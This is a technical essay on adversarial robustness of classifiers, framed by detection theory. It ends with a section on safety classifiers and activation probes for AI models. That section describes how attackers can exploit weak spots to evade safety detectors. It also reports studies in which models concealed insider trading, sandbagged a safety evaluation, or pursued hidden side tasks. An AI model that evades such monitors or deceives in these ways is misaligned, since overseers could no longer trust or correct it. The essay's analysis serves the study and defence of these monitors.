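The GLRT looks better when the noise is low. As the noise approaches zero, its error rate under the full attack falls to zero if at least one coordinate is stronger than the budget. The matched filter's error rate falls to zero only if the budget is below its critical value, ‖μ‖²/‖μ‖₁, which is a stricter condition. The GLRT also works unchanged with any number of classes, whereas Puranik and colleagues knew of no minimax rule for more than two.

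### The price in accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2018 that for some data a very accurate classifier can't be robust. They take the many weak features described earlier, which are reliable together but which an opponent can reverse, and add one strong feature that is right, say, 95% of the time.

Some inputs have a strong feature that points to class A and weak features that point to class B. Without an attack, nearly all of these inputs belong to class B, and they make up 5% of it. A classifier that gets 99% of class B right can therefore assign at most a fifth of them to A. The opponent can make 95% of class A look exactly like these inputs, so the classifier's robust accuracy on class A is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%.

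Bhagoji and colleagues show that this trade-off is absent when the budget limits the perturbation's length measured in standard deviations of the noise, because the same detector is then best for every budget size. An ordinary l2 budget in white noise meets this condition, so the matched filter is also the minimax detector in that case. The trade-off appears when the opponent's limit and the noise have different shapes, as with an l-infinity budget in white noise.

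*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) extends the trade-off beyond Gaussian classes and specially constructed data. It compares any classifier's error under an attack with a limited l2 budget to the lowest error possible without an attack. The difference is at most the sum of two terms and at least half that sum. The first term is how much the classifier's error without an attack exceeds the lowest possible, and the second is the probability that an input is close enough to the decision boundary for the attack to push it across.

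The trade-off comes from small regions where the more likely class differs from the one in the surrounding area. A classifier can ignore such a region and misclassify many of the inputs in it, or it can draw a boundary around the region and expose every input near that boundary to attack. When the attacker's budget is large compared with the width of the region, ignoring the region gives higher accuracy under attack but lower accuracy otherwise.

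For a broad family of smooth problems, Zhang and colleagues prove that over a range of attack budgets no learning method can achieve the best possible rates for both ordinary and robust error. The loss can be mild. In their one-dimensional example, achieving the best ordinary rate multiplies the extra error under attack by a factor that grows as n^(1/24), where n is the number of training examples. For a million examples that factor is about 1.8, up to a constant. These results describe the worst case over the whole family, so they don't show that classifying photographs of dogs and cats is one of the hard problems.

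### The price in data

In this theory, more data reduces only part of the error. Zhang and colleagues find that the attack increases error even when the designer knows the exact distribution of the data. Having to learn the distribution adds further error, because a robust detector needs a more accurate template.

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 for Gaussian classes with many weak coordinates. In their setting, a fixed number of examples is enough for good ordinary accuracy regardless of the number of coordinates, d, but robust accuracy under an l-infinity budget of ε requires a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²d. Their upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of log d. Bhagoji and colleagues closed this gap by deriving the exact minimum error for any number of examples.

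The effect can be large. Suppose the data have 10,000 coordinates, the mean in each coordinate is random with variance 0.03, the noise has variance 1, and the learner uses the average of its labeled examples as the template. Without an attack, a detector trained on one example is wrong 0.2% of the time. If an opponent can shift each coordinate by 0.1, it is wrong almost always, and a detector trained on five examples is wrong 96% of the time. With 20 examples, the error rate under attack falls to 0.4%.

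Without an attack, one training example is enough because the errors in the learned template mostly cancel in the score. Under an l-infinity attack, these errors add up because the opponent can exploit every weight, including those that come only from noise in the training data.

### Attacks the designer did not assume

A detector can be minimax for one budget and unusually weak against another. In the ten-coordinate example, the minimax detector uses only the first coordinate. An opponent with an l2 budget needs a perturbation of length 2 to reduce it to guessing. The most damaging perturbation of the same length gives the matched filter an error rate of only 16%.

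Something similar may happen in trained networks. *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluates ten CIFAR10 classifiers built to resist l-infinity attacks and reports that attacks measured in other ways reveal failures that the l-infinity test alone missed.

### Why sparsity helps, and when

A sparse signal puts its strength in a few coordinates, so more of it remains after g is applied. Designers can also make the detector sparse, even if the signal is not. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, first compress an image with sparse principal component analysis. Like ordinary principal component analysis, this summarizes an image by its strongest patterns of variation, but it limits each pattern to a few pixels.

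If a linear classifier takes the summary as input, we can combine both steps into one template w. Let m be the distance of an input's score from the threshold. To change the answer, an l-infinity perturbation must have size at least m/‖w‖₁, and an l2 perturbation must have length at least m/‖w‖. For example, a template of length 1 spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit has ‖w‖₁ = 28. If the same length is spread evenly over only 49 pixels, ‖w‖₁ is 7, and the l-infinity bound is four times as large for the same m.

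But sparsity may also change m. Steunou and colleagues emphasize that sparsity shrinks the norms in the denominators, but halving every weight would do that too, and the classifier would be no more robust because m would also halve. Sparsity helps only if it shrinks the norms by a larger factor than it shrinks m. In the digit example it brings no gain against an l2 budget, as with the concentrated signals earlier. In their experiments on handwritten digits and a two-class task made from CIFAR10, small nonlinear networks lost accuracy more slowly under attack with sparse components than with ordinary ones.

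### Does adversarial training find the same solution?

Nobody can write down μ for photographs, so engineers approximate the minimax detector by adversarial training. At each training step, they search for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the network's loss, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. They usually search by taking several small steps along the signs of the gradient, moving any coordinate that exceeds the budget back to its limit.

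In simple networks, the result resembles the theory. Elimadi's toy networks dropped exactly the features that the attack could erase, and Kumano's linear transformers approached the best template for an l2 budget. The evidence for image classifiers is less direct, because researchers can't list a classifier's features and measure how strong each one is. Kaur and colleagues found that the gradients of robust classifiers look more like the target class. This fits a template that has lost its faint coordinates, although other explanations are possible.

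A network that drops weak features does not necessarily keep the ones that people use. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) with four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, they searched for inputs to an image generator that produced pictures the two would confidently place in different classes. For example, one might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes and collected ten answers for each of 1,008 pictures.

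On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' 50% average is partly a result of the design, because when two classifiers disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one of them must match any given person. Still, none of the four matched people's choices much more often than the others did.

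A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had not helped generate the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. So robustly trained classifiers still judge pictures very differently from people, at least when the pictures are chosen to expose the difference. This is consistent with the minimax rule, which predicts that weak features will disappear but not that the remaining features will be the ones people use.

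### How robust are the best image classifiers?

RobustBench is a public ranking of robust image classifiers, which it tests with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the ranking's 186 models with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model for each benchmark as of July 2026. All four models date from 2024, and the ranking has none newer, so better models may exist elsewhere.

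| Benchmark | Budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary classifier, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR10 | l2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The last two columns overstate the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary classifiers often have better designs or more training data than the robust ones. When Bunzel compared all the robust models with ordinary models of the same or similar design, the average accuracy loss ranged from 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the l2 budget to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it was 8.5 points.

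The loss of accuracy has also shrunk over time. Without an attack, robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. Some of the early loss therefore came from designs and training methods that engineers could improve, not from an unavoidable trade-off.

All four top models use MeanSparse, a method applied after training that suppresses small deviations of the network's internal features from their averages. This loosely resembles the minimax rule, which also discards small values, but MeanSparse acts on learned features instead of pixels.

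### How far scaling can go

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether larger models and more data would solve the problem on CIFAR10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted a formula that predicts the loss from network size and the amount and quality of the data. Their best model used 300 million artificial images, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR10's training set, and reached 74% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The Gaussian theory also predicts that robustness requires more data, but nobody has derived the amount used here from it.

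The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and perfect artificial images. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips available in 2024. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest training run used a little over 10²¹ operations. It also assumes the methods of the time, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect better training algorithms and network designs to help.

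In a small study, they also showed people the images that AutoAttack had created against their best model. They estimate that people would give the original label only about 90% of the time. The attack had changed the other 10% or so enough that the label no longer fitted, for example by making a horse look like something else. A classifier that judged these images as people do would be marked wrong on them, so 100% robust accuracy would not be a sensible goal at this budget.

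The exact ceiling depends on which network the attacker targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that perturbations made to attack a robust network fool people more easily. The same budget might therefore produce fewer mislabeled images against an ordinary classifier and more against a better one.

Bhagoji and colleagues had looked for a limit in the data themselves. If an opponent can turn two images from different classes into the same image, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. The largest number of such pairs that share no images gives a lower limit on the error rate, without assuming Gaussian data. They applied this to 2,000 cat images and 2,000 horse images from CIFAR10. Under l-infinity budgets, the classes were so well separated that the limit was uninformative. Under l2 budgets, adversarial training stopped working at about 1.5, far below the budget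 at which the limit implies that no classifier can beat guessing.

This limit can miss the mislabeled images that Bartoldson and colleagues found, because an attacked image of a horse may look like a cat to people without being close, pixel by pixel, to any of the 2,000 cat photographs.

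## How well the theory predicts the behavior of deep networks

For a linear detector, the distance from an input to the decision boundary determines both how often random noise causes an error and how large a perturbation an opponent needs to cause one. These two quantities could be unrelated in a deep network, so measuring both on the same network tests whether the linear theory holds there.

### Errors in noise and the nearest error

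Suppose an image lies a distance D from a flat boundary, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. As with any linear detector in white noise, the error rate is Q(D/σ), and solving for D gives

D = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. If 1% of noisy copies are misclassified, D is 2.33σ. With a σ of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the nearest error should be 0.23 away. The noise itself has a typical length of 5.5 in a CIFAR10 image, 24 times as long.

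Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested this formula on CIFAR10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used a multi-step attack to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line, whether the network was trained on clean or noisy images. A CIFAR10 network trained on attacked images fit the prediction worst, and its errors were farther away than predicted. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so the test does not cover larger distances.

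They also examined two single images, counting only noisy copies that the network assigned to one particular wrong class.

| Image | Noise σ | Copies assigned to the wrong class | Predicted distance | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.04 | 0.21% ("frog") | 0.115 | 0.159 |
| ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.1% ("miniature poodle") | 0.246 | 0.189 |

The paper gives the first prediction as 0.081, but its formula gives 0.115. With the corrected value, both predictions are within about 40% of the measured distance, although the noise in the ImageNet picture was 166 times as long as the perturbation.

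The result counts against an early idea that adversarial inputs lie in tiny pockets, so sparse that random noise never lands in them. In two-dimensional slices through these images, the errors produced by noise and by the attack belonged to the same connected region. But the formula only relates two measurements of one network and does not derive either from the data, so it cannot explain why the network makes errors in noise.

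### A harder test with rare errors

If the boundary is flat, the theory also predicts how rarely an error should result from noise only a few times longer than the shortest adversarial perturbation. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, attacked networks that each distinguish two classes. For every image they could attack successfully, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the shortest attack they had found. The table shows the share of these test images whose classification changed under at least one random perturbation. The last column gives the share that a flat boundary would imply.

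| Dataset | Coordinates | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | Flat boundary, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 0.09% | 13% | 57% | 99% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 0.36% | 5% | 36% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR10 | 3,072 | 0.17% | 3% | 41% | 0.003% |

The general pattern fits the theory, since perturbations twice as long as the attack almost never worked. The exact predictions are far off in both directions, but they are so sensitive to the distance to the boundary that modest errors in it could explain much of the discrepancy. On CIFAR10, a flat boundary about 40% closer than the distance found by the attack would produce the observed 41%. The attack may have missed closer errors, or the boundary may curve toward the images. On Fashion-MNIST, a flat boundary would have to be about 20% farther away to match the observed result, and the actual boundary probably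 curves away from the images.

For inputs with 150,528 coordinates, a flat decision boundary implies that random perturbations ten times as long as the attack should essentially never change the predicted class. But two ImageNet classifiers changed their predictions at rates of 2.5% and 1.4% under perturbations of that length.

### What the noise test says about defenses

For images that already contain Gaussian noise, a related result holds for any classifier. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a classifier misclassifies a given share of noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within σ Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit, and any other shape puts the typical noisy copy closer to an error. Ford and colleagues found that their five networks were close to the limit.

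A network can therefore become much more robust on noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. For the typical noisy copy of an image to lie at least 0.5 from an error when σ is 0.1, the error rate must be below 3 in 10 million. Training on noisy images leaves the error rate far above that level. A network trained on CIFAR10 images with added noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its training images correctly in that noise, but only 77.5% of new images.

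Engineers can quickly check a proposed defense by measuring its accuracy in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues tested several defenses that stronger attacks had already defeated, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in the noise. The defenses had made errors harder for an attack to find without moving them farther from the original images.

The check can also reject a defense that works. A network trained on attacked MNIST digits resisted small changes to each pixel, but in Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.3 its accuracy was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to make each pixel black or white before classifying the digit. A flat boundary models such a network poorly, because this step removes any change too small to cross the pixel's threshold, but larger noise can flip the pixel completely.

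Robustness to noise does not extend to every other disturbance. When Ford and colleagues strongly reduced the contrast of CIFAR10 images, an ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, while one trained on attacked images was only 55.3% accurate. The minimax rule might explain this, because it ignores coordinates with weak signals, and lower contrast weakens the signal in every coordinate.

### Does a larger image make a weaker detector?

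Tanay and Griffin object to the argument from dimension on the grounds that the score grows along with the attack's effect on it. This objection holds only if the template matches the image. In a newly initialized unit with d inputs, the weights have a typical size of 1/√d and signs unrelated to the image. If the pixels have a typical size of 1, the score's typical size stays near 1 as d grows, while an l-infinity attack of size ε changes the score by about ε√d.

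In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved that networks with random weights follow the √d law, largely regardless of architecture. To test whether the law still holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks on each size. Accuracy did not change, but the sum of the absolute gradients grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became more vulnerable to perturbations of the same size per pixel.

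Copying pixels to enlarge an image adds no information, so it should not make the best detector more vulnerable. The detector could average the 64 copies of each pixel in the largest images, which would divide each weight by 64 and leave the sum of the absolute weights unchanged. Ordinary training did not produce this solution. Training on attacked images brought the networks closer to it, and with a large enough training budget the dependence on image size disappeared, though the networks lost some accuracy.

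The extra vulnerability therefore came from how the networks learned, not from the images or from an optimal use of their evidence.

### A comparison with the best possible classifier

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) object to explaining fragility by the difference between random and aligned perturbations, because every detector, including the best one, has that gap. They argue that a network should instead be compared with the best classifier under the same attack.

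The simplest example has d random points in d dimensions, each in its own class. A classifier that picks the nearest point can withstand a perturbation of length √(d/2), which is 39 when d is the number of coordinates in a CIFAR10 image. Suppose instead that a linear network's output for each class must be 1 for that class's point and exactly 0 for every other point. The template for each class must then be perpendicular to the other d − 1 points, which leaves only one direction. The class's own point has length √d but typically has a component of only about 1 along that direction, so a perturbation of roughly constant length can fool the network, however large d becomes.

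Like the decorrelating receiver, this network removes all cross-talk, even when doing so also removes most of the useful signal. The example shows that a perfectly accurate classifier can be √d times less robust than necessary, but real networks do not have to output exactly zero for every wrong class.

The experimental evidence is limited. In small ReLU networks with 12 inputs, the estimated robustness was about a third of the best classifier's. For ImageNet, Gao and colleagues predicted the perturbations needed to make one network classify four photographs of English springers as Afghan hounds. The predictions imply lengths from 2.8 to 7.6, while the measured lengths were all between 5.8 and 5.9. Such uniform lengths may reflect the attack's step size more than the distance to the decision boundary. The benchmark also gives a high estimate of the best classifier's robustness, because it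 uses half the distance between two different photographs, and a much smaller change might make a springer look like an Afghan hound.

### Boundaries tilted toward the data

Tanay and Griffin's alternative explanation starts from a boundary halfway between the class means and perpendicular to the line joining them. Tilting this boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary changes few classifications but brings the boundary closer to every input. If the data vary a thousand times less along the tilt direction than along the line joining the means, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs but brings the boundary about six times closer to the class means.

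A classifier's boundary can tilt to cancel noise, as the template Σ⁻¹μ does, and this improves accuracy. It can also tilt because the classifier has fitted chance peculiarities of a limited training set. Diagonal loading limits both kinds of tilt.

Tanay and Griffin produced the second kind with their images of random pixels on the left and solid black or white on the right. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier could label reliably. A linear classifier that tolerated errors on these images tilted by 3 degrees. A linear classifier forced to classify every training image correctly tilted by 87 degrees, and a faint, fine-grained perturbation that looked meaningless then fooled it. This partly answers the earlier objection about appearance, because it shows that a linear classifier can have adversarial examples that look like those of a deep network.

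Overfitting may also explain adversarial examples in deep networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found some support for this: as training continued, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and stopping earlier gave more robust networks. But overfitting cannot be the whole explanation. In Ilyas and colleagues' relabeling experiments, new networks learned to classify new photographs, which they could not have learned from chance patterns in one training set.

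*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on attacked images removes the tilt. In its experiments, the perturbed images that fooled networks trained this way stayed closer to the region of natural images. This fits the conjecture, but the minimax rule also predicts that such training reduces the weights on weak, low-variance directions.

### Curvature and attacks in many steps

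When an attacker moves an input a distance L along the gradient, the linear part of the change in score is proportional to L, while the leading correction for curvature is proportional to L². The linear theory should therefore work for small L and become less accurate as L grows.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues could use the gradients at unperturbed images to predict how vulnerable networks were to perturbations of at most 0.5% of the pixel range. CIFAR10 networks trained in several different ways fell on almost the same curve relating average gradient size to the share of images whose classification a multi-step attack could change.

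The results differ at 8/255, a budget about six times as large. Aleksander Madry and colleagues reported in 2017 that a single gradient-sign step reduced an ordinary CIFAR10 network's accuracy to 32.7%, while many small steps reduced it to 3.5%. A network trained only on single-step attacks classified 95.1% of single-step attacks correctly, but none of the multi-step ones. Its gradient at the original image no longer pointed to the nearby errors.

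The two-input network from the first section shows why recalculating the gradient helps. At (2, 1) its score is 5 and its template is (3, −1). Suppose an opponent wants to lower the score and can move the input a distance of 1.58.

| Attack | Final input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if the template stayed the same | (0.5, 1.5) | 0 |
| One step | (0.5, 1.5) | 2.0 |
| Two equal steps | (0.69, 0.69) | 1.4 |
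| Best possible | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 |

Halfway through the single step, the input crosses into the region where the template is (1, 1). The rest of the step then raises the second coordinate, which now increases the score. An opponent who recalculates the gradient at the crossing instead lowers both coordinates. Even the best attack does less damage than the linear formula predicts, so the success of many small steps shows that a single step is a poor measure of a network's fragility, not that the network is more fragile than the formula implies.

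In 2018, Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues reported measurements of trained image networks suggesting that the boundary is flat in most directions but strongly curved in a few. A year later, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that training on attacked images greatly reduces the curvature of the loss near an image. Penalizing curvature directly also made networks more robust. The more robust networks were closer to linear near the image, which is evidence against the claim that networks are fragile because they are too linear. Fragility depends more on the length of the template relative to the score's distance from the threshold.

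### Concentration in high dimensions

A rival explanation is that high-dimensional geometry makes fragility unavoidable, whatever the classifier learns. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied a problem in which the two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. If a classifier is wrong on one in a million points of the inner sphere, half of that sphere's points must lie within about 0.21 of an error, although two random points on it are typically 1.41 apart. The reason, called concentration of measure, is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any set that covers a substantial part of it.

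Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved similar limits in the same year for data whose probability density has an upper bound. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that photographs do not spread out to fill the dimensions that higher resolution adds. Neighboring pixels become more alike as resolution increases, so the data become more concentrated.

In some versions, this account and detection theory describe the same mechanism. Sutton and colleagues analyze two classes that fill balls of radius 1, with centers 0.05 on either side of a flat boundary. In 10,000 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the centers lie five standard deviations from the boundary. The classifier is almost always right, but a perturbation of length 0.05 can move a typical point to the boundary. Apart from the scale, this is nearly the same as the earlier example with 10,000 weak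 coordinates.

The accounts differ about whether another classifier could do better on the same data. If the geometry of the data set the limit, changing the classifier could not help much. Training on attacked images already shows that ordinary networks are well short of any such limit, and Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, provide further evidence without that kind of training. A kernel machine scores an input x by comparing it with the stored training examples:

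f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

The kernel K measures the similarity between two inputs, and training sets the weights αᵢ. With a Gaussian kernel, similarity changes smoothly with the ordinary distance between the inputs, but large weights can still make the total score change steeply.

Kernel machines were consistently more robust than ordinary networks, by up to 40 percentage points on tasks with several classes and 70 points on tasks with two. In some of these comparisons, they were about as accurate as the networks on unperturbed images. On Fashion-MNIST, though not on every dataset, the typical image needed a larger perturbation to fool an ordinary kernel machine than to fool two small networks trained on attacked images. The tests also included attacks that do not need gradients, to check that the kernel machines were not robust only to attacks that rely on them.

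Both kinds of model used the same images, so neither the images nor their dimension can explain the difference. A plausible reason is that a smooth kernel discourages the classifier from relying on fine detail, much as diagonal loading does. Consistent with this, some kernel machines that learn which input directions to emphasize became less robust after more rounds of learning. But an earlier study found kernel classifiers fragile, and Yadav and colleagues attribute the robustness of their Gaussian models partly to careful tuning.

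### Boundaries that bend around the data

In 2021 Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel proposed that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface. They suggested that training first brings the decision boundary close to this surface, then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that it passes just to one side of each training image. In their model, a small step off the surface is enough to cross the boundary.

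This account predicts that perturbations confined to the surface must be much larger than unrestricted ones, and they were in the original experiments, which estimated the surface with another network. Detection theory predicts this too, because Σ⁻¹ gives large weights to directions in which natural images hardly vary.

The accounts differ more on whether perturbations carry information. Fixed perturbations can fool a network on many inputs, and the relabeling experiments found that perturbations contain real information about the class they imitate. There would be little reason to expect either result if each image had its own dimple. Dimples may better describe the quirks of individual networks, which Crawford and colleagues estimated to cause most successful attacks at the smallest perturbation budget they tested.

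### Could robust classifiers be too hard to find?

Another possibility is that robust classifiers exist but take too much computation to find. In 2018 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which a modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm from a broad class can find it. For the same problem, an accurate but fragile classifier is easy to learn.

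The enormous amount of computation that Bartoldson and colleagues projected for human-level robustness is consistent with this idea, but a shortage of data or inefficient training methods could also explain it. Nobody has shown that photographs resemble the constructed problem. A training method that matched human robustness with little computation would refute the explanation for images, while failure to find one would be much weaker evidence for it.

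### Perturbations that influence people

Adversarial perturbations might also influence people slightly if they contain real but faint evidence, but should not if they only exploit quirks of a network. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations made to fool several networks also increased people's errors when they saw the images for less than a tenth of a second.

In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of the same picture, perturbed toward different classes, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version perturbed toward "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of 255 brightness steps. The effect was small, and people still recognized the original object.

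These perturbations came from groups of networks, which favors features that several networks share. The results therefore support the idea that some adversarial features are real patterns, but they do not show that a perturbation made for a single network would influence a person. They also do not explain why the same pattern that slightly shifts a person's preference can reverse a network's answer.

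### Predictions and results

The table compares the main predictions with the evidence.

| Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate in Gaussian noise determines the distance to the nearest error | Close for most CIFAR10 and ImageNet images, but wrong for a robust MNIST network | Good approximation for ordinary networks |
| A flat boundary also predicts rare errors in noise | Far too few predicted on CIFAR10, too many on Fashion-MNIST | Fails in detail |
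| Vulnerability grows with √d | True for convolutional networks after ordinary training, but not for linear classifiers or after strong training on attacked images | Depends on training, not on dimension alone |
| Boundaries tilt along low-variance directions | Shown in linear classifiers, with indirect evidence in deep networks | Plausible, and partly the same as Σ⁻¹μ |
| One gradient step is nearly the best attack | Gradients predict vulnerability at 0.5% of the pixel range, but many steps work much better at 8/255 | Holds only for small budgets |
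| High-dimensional geometry makes fragility unavoidable | Networks are near the limit on noisy images, but other classifiers are more robust on the same photographs | Does not explain the fragility of ordinary networks |
| Boundaries bend around individual images | Perturbations along the data surface are larger, but many perturbations carry class information | At most part of the explanation |
| Robust classifiers are too hard to compute | Proved for a constructed problem | Untested for photographs |
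| Perturbations contain evidence that people also use | Small but consistent effects on people's choices | Supported for perturbations made from several networks |

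## What follows for safety classifiers and activation probes

AI developers use feature detectors to find requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and researchers are testing whether others can detect signs of deception by a model. Some of these detectors are language models trained to classify text, and others are probes, which use activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe requires almost no extra computation because the model already computes the activations.

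### Why a linear probe is a matched filter

A linear probe computes the score w·h + b, where h is a list of activations, often several thousand from one layer. The simplest choice for the template w is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless examples, s = μ₁ − μ₀. If the examples scatter around these averages like white Gaussian noise, this difference-of-means probe is the matched filter for s.

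Researchers more often use logistic regression, which chooses w and b so that the score approximates the log odds that an input is harmful. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, Bayes' rule gives these log odds as

sᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½ sᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₁ + μ₀) + ln( P(harmful) / P(harmless) ).

The first term is the inner product of h with Σ⁻¹s, so an ideal logistic probe is the matched filter for colored noise. The last term depends on how common harmful examples were in the training data. It is zero for balanced data, but would be −11.5 if one input in 100,000 were harmful. The default threshold of a probe trained on balanced data is therefore suited to deployment where half of all inputs are harmful.

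Difference-of-means and logistic probes can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained both on textbook-style medical statements to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. On abbreviated clinical notes, the hardest style, the difference-of-means probe's area under the ROC curve was 0.07 higher on average. The researchers attribute this to the logistic probe's penalty on large weights, which they think tied it too closely to the textbook examples. Another possible cause, based on detection theory, is that Σ⁻¹ cancels the noise in textbook prose and does so less well when a new style changes the noise.

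A probe also loses separation if the signal's direction changes. In white noise, a template at an angle θ to the signal keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this by training logistic probes to recognize harmful requests in four language models, then applying them unchanged to later versions of those models. In the versions trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the direction from harmless to harmful requests had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. The formula predicts that the probes would keep 82% to 86% of the available separation, but they kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to the probes' templates, so it could not affect the scores.

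### What the ROC area leaves out

Researchers usually summarize a probe's accuracy by the area under its ROC curve. This is the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. If both sets of scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two such scores has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so

area = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

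Suppose a detector has a d′ of 4 and an operator sets its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The table shows what happens if the inputs change but the threshold does not.

| Change in the inputs | d′ | ROC area | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.998 | 0.1% | 82% |
| Harmful inputs score 2 standard deviations lower | 2 | 0.92 | 0.1% | 14% |
| Harmless inputs score 1 standard deviation higher | 3 | 0.98 | 1.8% | 82% |

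In the second row, the detector has become nearly useless at its threshold, although its area of 0.92 still looks good. In the third, the area barely changes, but false alarms become 18 times as common.

The area under the ROC curve is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of that range, so a detector that catches nothing at those rates can still have an area of 0.999. The area is also an average over harmful examples. If one harmful example in a hundred scores below every harmless one, the area falls by only about 0.01, but an attacker who learns what those examples have in common can use it to evade the detector every time.

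### When misuse is rare

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and one in 100,000 is meant to cause serious harm. The detector in the first row catches 82 of the 100 harmful requests and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 123 is real. The operator could raise the threshold until half of the alarms were real, but the detector would then catch only about 30 harmful requests a day.

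The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. Refusing 10,000 harmless requests out of 10 million may be tolerable, but investigating 10,000 users a day would take a large staff.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimized the miss rate on attacks plus ten times the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts. For a Gaussian detector with a d′ of 4, this rule gives a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and a detection rate of 92%. If one request in 100,000 were an attack, using this rule would mean counting one missed attack as about as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

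### Probes for deception and sabotage

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect deception in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The tests included scenarios in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The ROC areas ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that gave a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Honest responses in the test scenarios resemble deceptive ones more than ordinary chat does, so they could cause more false alarms. The researchers did not consider the probes a robust defense.

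In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. They then tested the probes on AI agents, some of which had instructions to pursue a hidden side task while doing legitimate work. After each step, the researchers appended a question about whether the agent had worked on a hidden task, and scored the step by the difference in the probe's output between the answers "No" and "Yes".

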